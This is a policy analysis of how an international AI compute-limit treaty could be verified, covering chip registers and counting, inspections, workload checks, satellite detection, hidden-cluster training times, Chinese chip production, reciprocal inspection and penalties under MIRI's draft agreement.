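*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work, three using technology and three relying on people. The technical methods were the least ready, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) still reported unsolved problems in several parts of the process.

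| Step | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | Registers backed by sales and company records | Available now |
| Count chips | Factory inspections, serial numbers and checks on random samples | Available now with physical access |
| Count chips remotely | Chips that securely report their own location | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Inspect sites | Inspectors, cameras and seals | Available now with physical access |
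| Limit what chips can do together | Slower connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Check workloads from outside | Power meters, network devices and repeated calculations | Needs research and new equipment |
| Check workloads from inside | Security features built into chips | Exist, but are too easy to hack |
| Gather intelligence | Satellites, spies and electricity records | In use, but weak against small sites |
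| Hear from staff | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Available now, with uncertain results |

A country could choose to cheat at whichever step was weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden project in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a government that wanted to cheat would build a secret one.

**Declaring data centres.** Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers. The country would update the register at least every 90 days. Companies could keep large data centres where they were, but might have to move small clusters into bigger facilities and use them over the internet.

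**Counting chips.** Inspectors would need an independent count to compare with the register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

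Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging and installation until it was destroyed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for data centres because fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, whereas the world has thousands of data centres, most of which do little AI work.

**Inspecting sites.** At declared facilities, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed them. If one country suspected a secret site in the other, it could ask for a challenge inspection. MIRI's draft would require the accused country to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

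However, the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would then have to depend on its own spies. A country that wanted reliable inspections would do better to insist on a few each year that nobody could veto.

**Checking workloads.** A declared data centre could still train a forbidden model, so its operator would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun random parts of the work on a trusted computer to check that the results approximately matched. Power meters would show whether the chips were drawing more power than the declared jobs required. Devices on the network could record samples of the data passing between chips.

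These methods leave room for error. If a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, it uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 97% of them, 216,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. At half their maximum speed, the chips could perform about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. That is below MIRI's limit for training new models, but nearly eight times its limit for further training of existing ones.

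Slowing the connections between chips would be simpler. Engineers could put chips in groups of 128, for example, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still run text models, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to join efficiently in a large training run.

Ideally, chips would keep signed records of the computations they run, which would reveal more than any outside measurement. But researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024 alone. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that secure versions of these technologies for AI chips would take two to five years to develop. If inspectors had no other way to check chips, they could switch them off and confirm that they stayed off.

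**Gathering intelligence.** Large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that correctly identified every AI data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

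A government could also try to hide a larger site, for example in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting one on the seabed. This is technically possible even for a data center with 100,000 H100s, but large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. Underground sites would probably be an easier way to cheat.

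**Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers.** A secret project would need skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, only hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these people and notice if some of them disappeared from their usual jobs. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers would be less likely to come forward if few people knew about the project or if those people were loyal, so a small team inside a military base might keep its secret for a long time.

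### How long a hidden cluster would need

The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Training programs never use a chip's full speed, so Scher and colleagues assume half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform about 15.8 quadrillion operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models, in two years.

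A company could legally keep those 16 chips outside the monitored facilities. The table shows how much faster a larger, illegal cluster would be. It includes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP because the bans in the four complete proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
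| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Almost impossible from outside |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Fairly easy, unless somebody conceals it |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Easy, and difficult to conceal |

At a utilisation of 25% instead of 50%, all of these times would double.

A low limit is therefore easy to break in secret. A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably not detect it. But the resulting model would not be a superintelligence. The same cluster would need 35 days just to match the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

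A limit of 10²⁷ is much harder to break in secret, because a cheater would need a very large site or several years. But it would allow developers to train models with hundreds of times as much computation as V3, and some of those might be dangerous. A low limit leaves a safety margin in case inspectors miss some cheating.

A concealed cluster of 10,000 chips is the most worrying case in the table. It could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 15 times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government worked hard to hide them.

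A government could also divide a project among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips split across 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes. Even if the split raised costs by 30%, a state could afford it.

Better algorithms would make hiding chips easier still. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, about 1,100 hidden chips could do in two years what 10,000 can do today. Satellites would usually miss a cluster that small, though they usually find one of 10,000 chips. A limit on computation would therefore become less effective each year unless governments also slowed research or kept lowering the limit.

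### Counting chips that China makes itself

Sales records help American officials count China's Nvidia chips, but not the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures. To count those, inspectors would have to monitor the Chinese factories that make the processors and memory and the plants that package them. MIRI's draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

Small errors would matter, because if inspectors missed 2% of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, China could assemble a hidden cluster of 17,600 in a year. Comparing several sets of records would help inspectors find undeclared chips. For example, if memory factories shipped more memory than the declared processors needed, some processors might be missing from the register.

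Koopmanschap and Barten think the plants needed for advanced AI chips are too large and complex for China or any other country to build in secret, and expect this to remain true for some years. The greater risk is that a known factory makes more chips than it reports.

Each country might also distrust the other's hardware, because a chip's records of its own work can be trusted only if the company that made the chip can be. US inspectors would worry that Huawei had built in a way to falsify the records. China would have a similar worry about Nvidia chips, especially if they included a remote off switch, which is one of the options in MIRI's draft.

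Baker and colleagues suggest putting monitoring devices outside the chips. Both countries would agree on a simple public design, watch the devices being made, scan them and take some apart. The inspected country would want to be sure that the devices were not spying on it, and the inspecting country that nobody could tamper with them.

Repeating Chinese calculations would be harder, because American inspectors who used Huawei chips would be relying on the hardware they were trying to check. They could ask Chinese engineers to convert the code for American chips, or make other computers imitate Huawei's, but imitation could need about 10,000 times as much computing and would work only for tiny samples. A shared computing centre would also need two layers of security, with one country supplying and protecting the machines and the other controlling what information left the building.

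Chip independence would also remove a reward for accepting inspectors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that countries should be able to import the most advanced chips only if they complied with international safeguards. This would be a strong incentive only for countries that can't make such chips themselves.

MIRI's draft would still give the United States some control. Any transfer of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States could keep blocking China from getting the machines it needs. The council could also cap annual chip production. If China were close to independence in chipmaking, it might see these rules as a way to keep it permanently behind and demand access to the tools before signing.

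### When China inspects the United States

China does most of the inspecting in one of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, although Americans often discuss verification as a way to catch China cheating. In the scenario, an American company working with the US government builds a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China fails to steal the system. Beijing fears an intelligence explosion and threatens war unless American development slows down.

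The two governments make a mostly one-sided agreement to avoid a possible nuclear war. Chinese inspectors check that American AI is advancing slowly. There is less to check in China because it has few chips. In return for letting the United States keep its lead, China might get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

The story was set in early 2026 and was not meant as a forecast, but its logic still applies. Inspectors would go where the chips are, so while the United States has most of them, a verified limit would put more foreign inspectors in Texas than in Inner Mongolia. American companies would worry that the inspectors might steal their models. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that generals would worry that the inspectors might learn which buildings to attack.

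If China had its own large supply of chips, the agreement would have to be reciprocal. The United States would ask for equal access to Chinese data centres, and each government could punish an obstructive inspection with one of its own. This would be fairer and perhaps more stable, but inspectors would have more sites to check and both governments would have more secrets to protect.

### What happens after a violation

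Koopmanschap and Barten cover how inspectors would detect a violation but leave open what response would deter one. The evidence would often be ambiguous. A power meter might show 5% more electricity use than expected because of a forbidden training run, a faulty sensor or a hot week.

Baker and colleagues propose that in such cases the inspecting country first ask for an explanation and then carry out a focused investigation. If it still had doubts, it could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. These steps would let a government show that it had made an innocent mistake before anyone punished it.

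Under MIRI's draft, the accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

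These deadlines are short enough for inspectors to arrive before a large training run finishes, but not a small one. Five days for an explanation and one day to open a site come to six days, even if the council decides immediately. In that time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would need 117 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A larger problem is that the council acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block any penalty against itself. The intermediate penalties would work well against other countries but poorly against the two that matter most. The real penalties between those two would be the ones each could impose alone.

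The draft would allow a government with credible evidence of a forbidden project to act without the council's permission. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states could conduct narrow cyber and military operations if other methods, including sanctions, were ineffective. A country that withdrew from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack any project aimed at superintelligence.

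The last step of the most demanding agreement is therefore close to MAIM. The main difference is that MIRI's draft sets exact, public limits in advance and lets parties complain, investigate and apply pressure before anyone uses force.

A government that took Protective Actions would also have to identify its targets publicly, state what would end the operation, and stop once the other side had verifiably complied. All members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these rules. That promise would be hard to keep, because a Chinese government whose data centre had just been bombed might deny that the rules allowed the attack, and no court could force Beijing to accept the American interpretation.

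Graduated penalties are safer than sabotage threats if there is time to use them and the violation is reversible. A government can lift sanctions after a false alarm, but it can't undo a missile strike. However, economic pressure works slowly, and both governments know it would achieve little if a rival were weeks away from an intelligence explosion. Deterrence would then have to rely mainly on the threat of sabotage, as it does in MAIM.

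China's dependence on American chips gives Washington an effective penalty that is stronger than a complaint but short of an attack. Washington can delay one shipment, then stop all of them, and resume deliveries when inspectors are satisfied. If China no longer needed American chips, Washington would instead have to impose tariffs or broader sanctions, or lift its own limits on AI.
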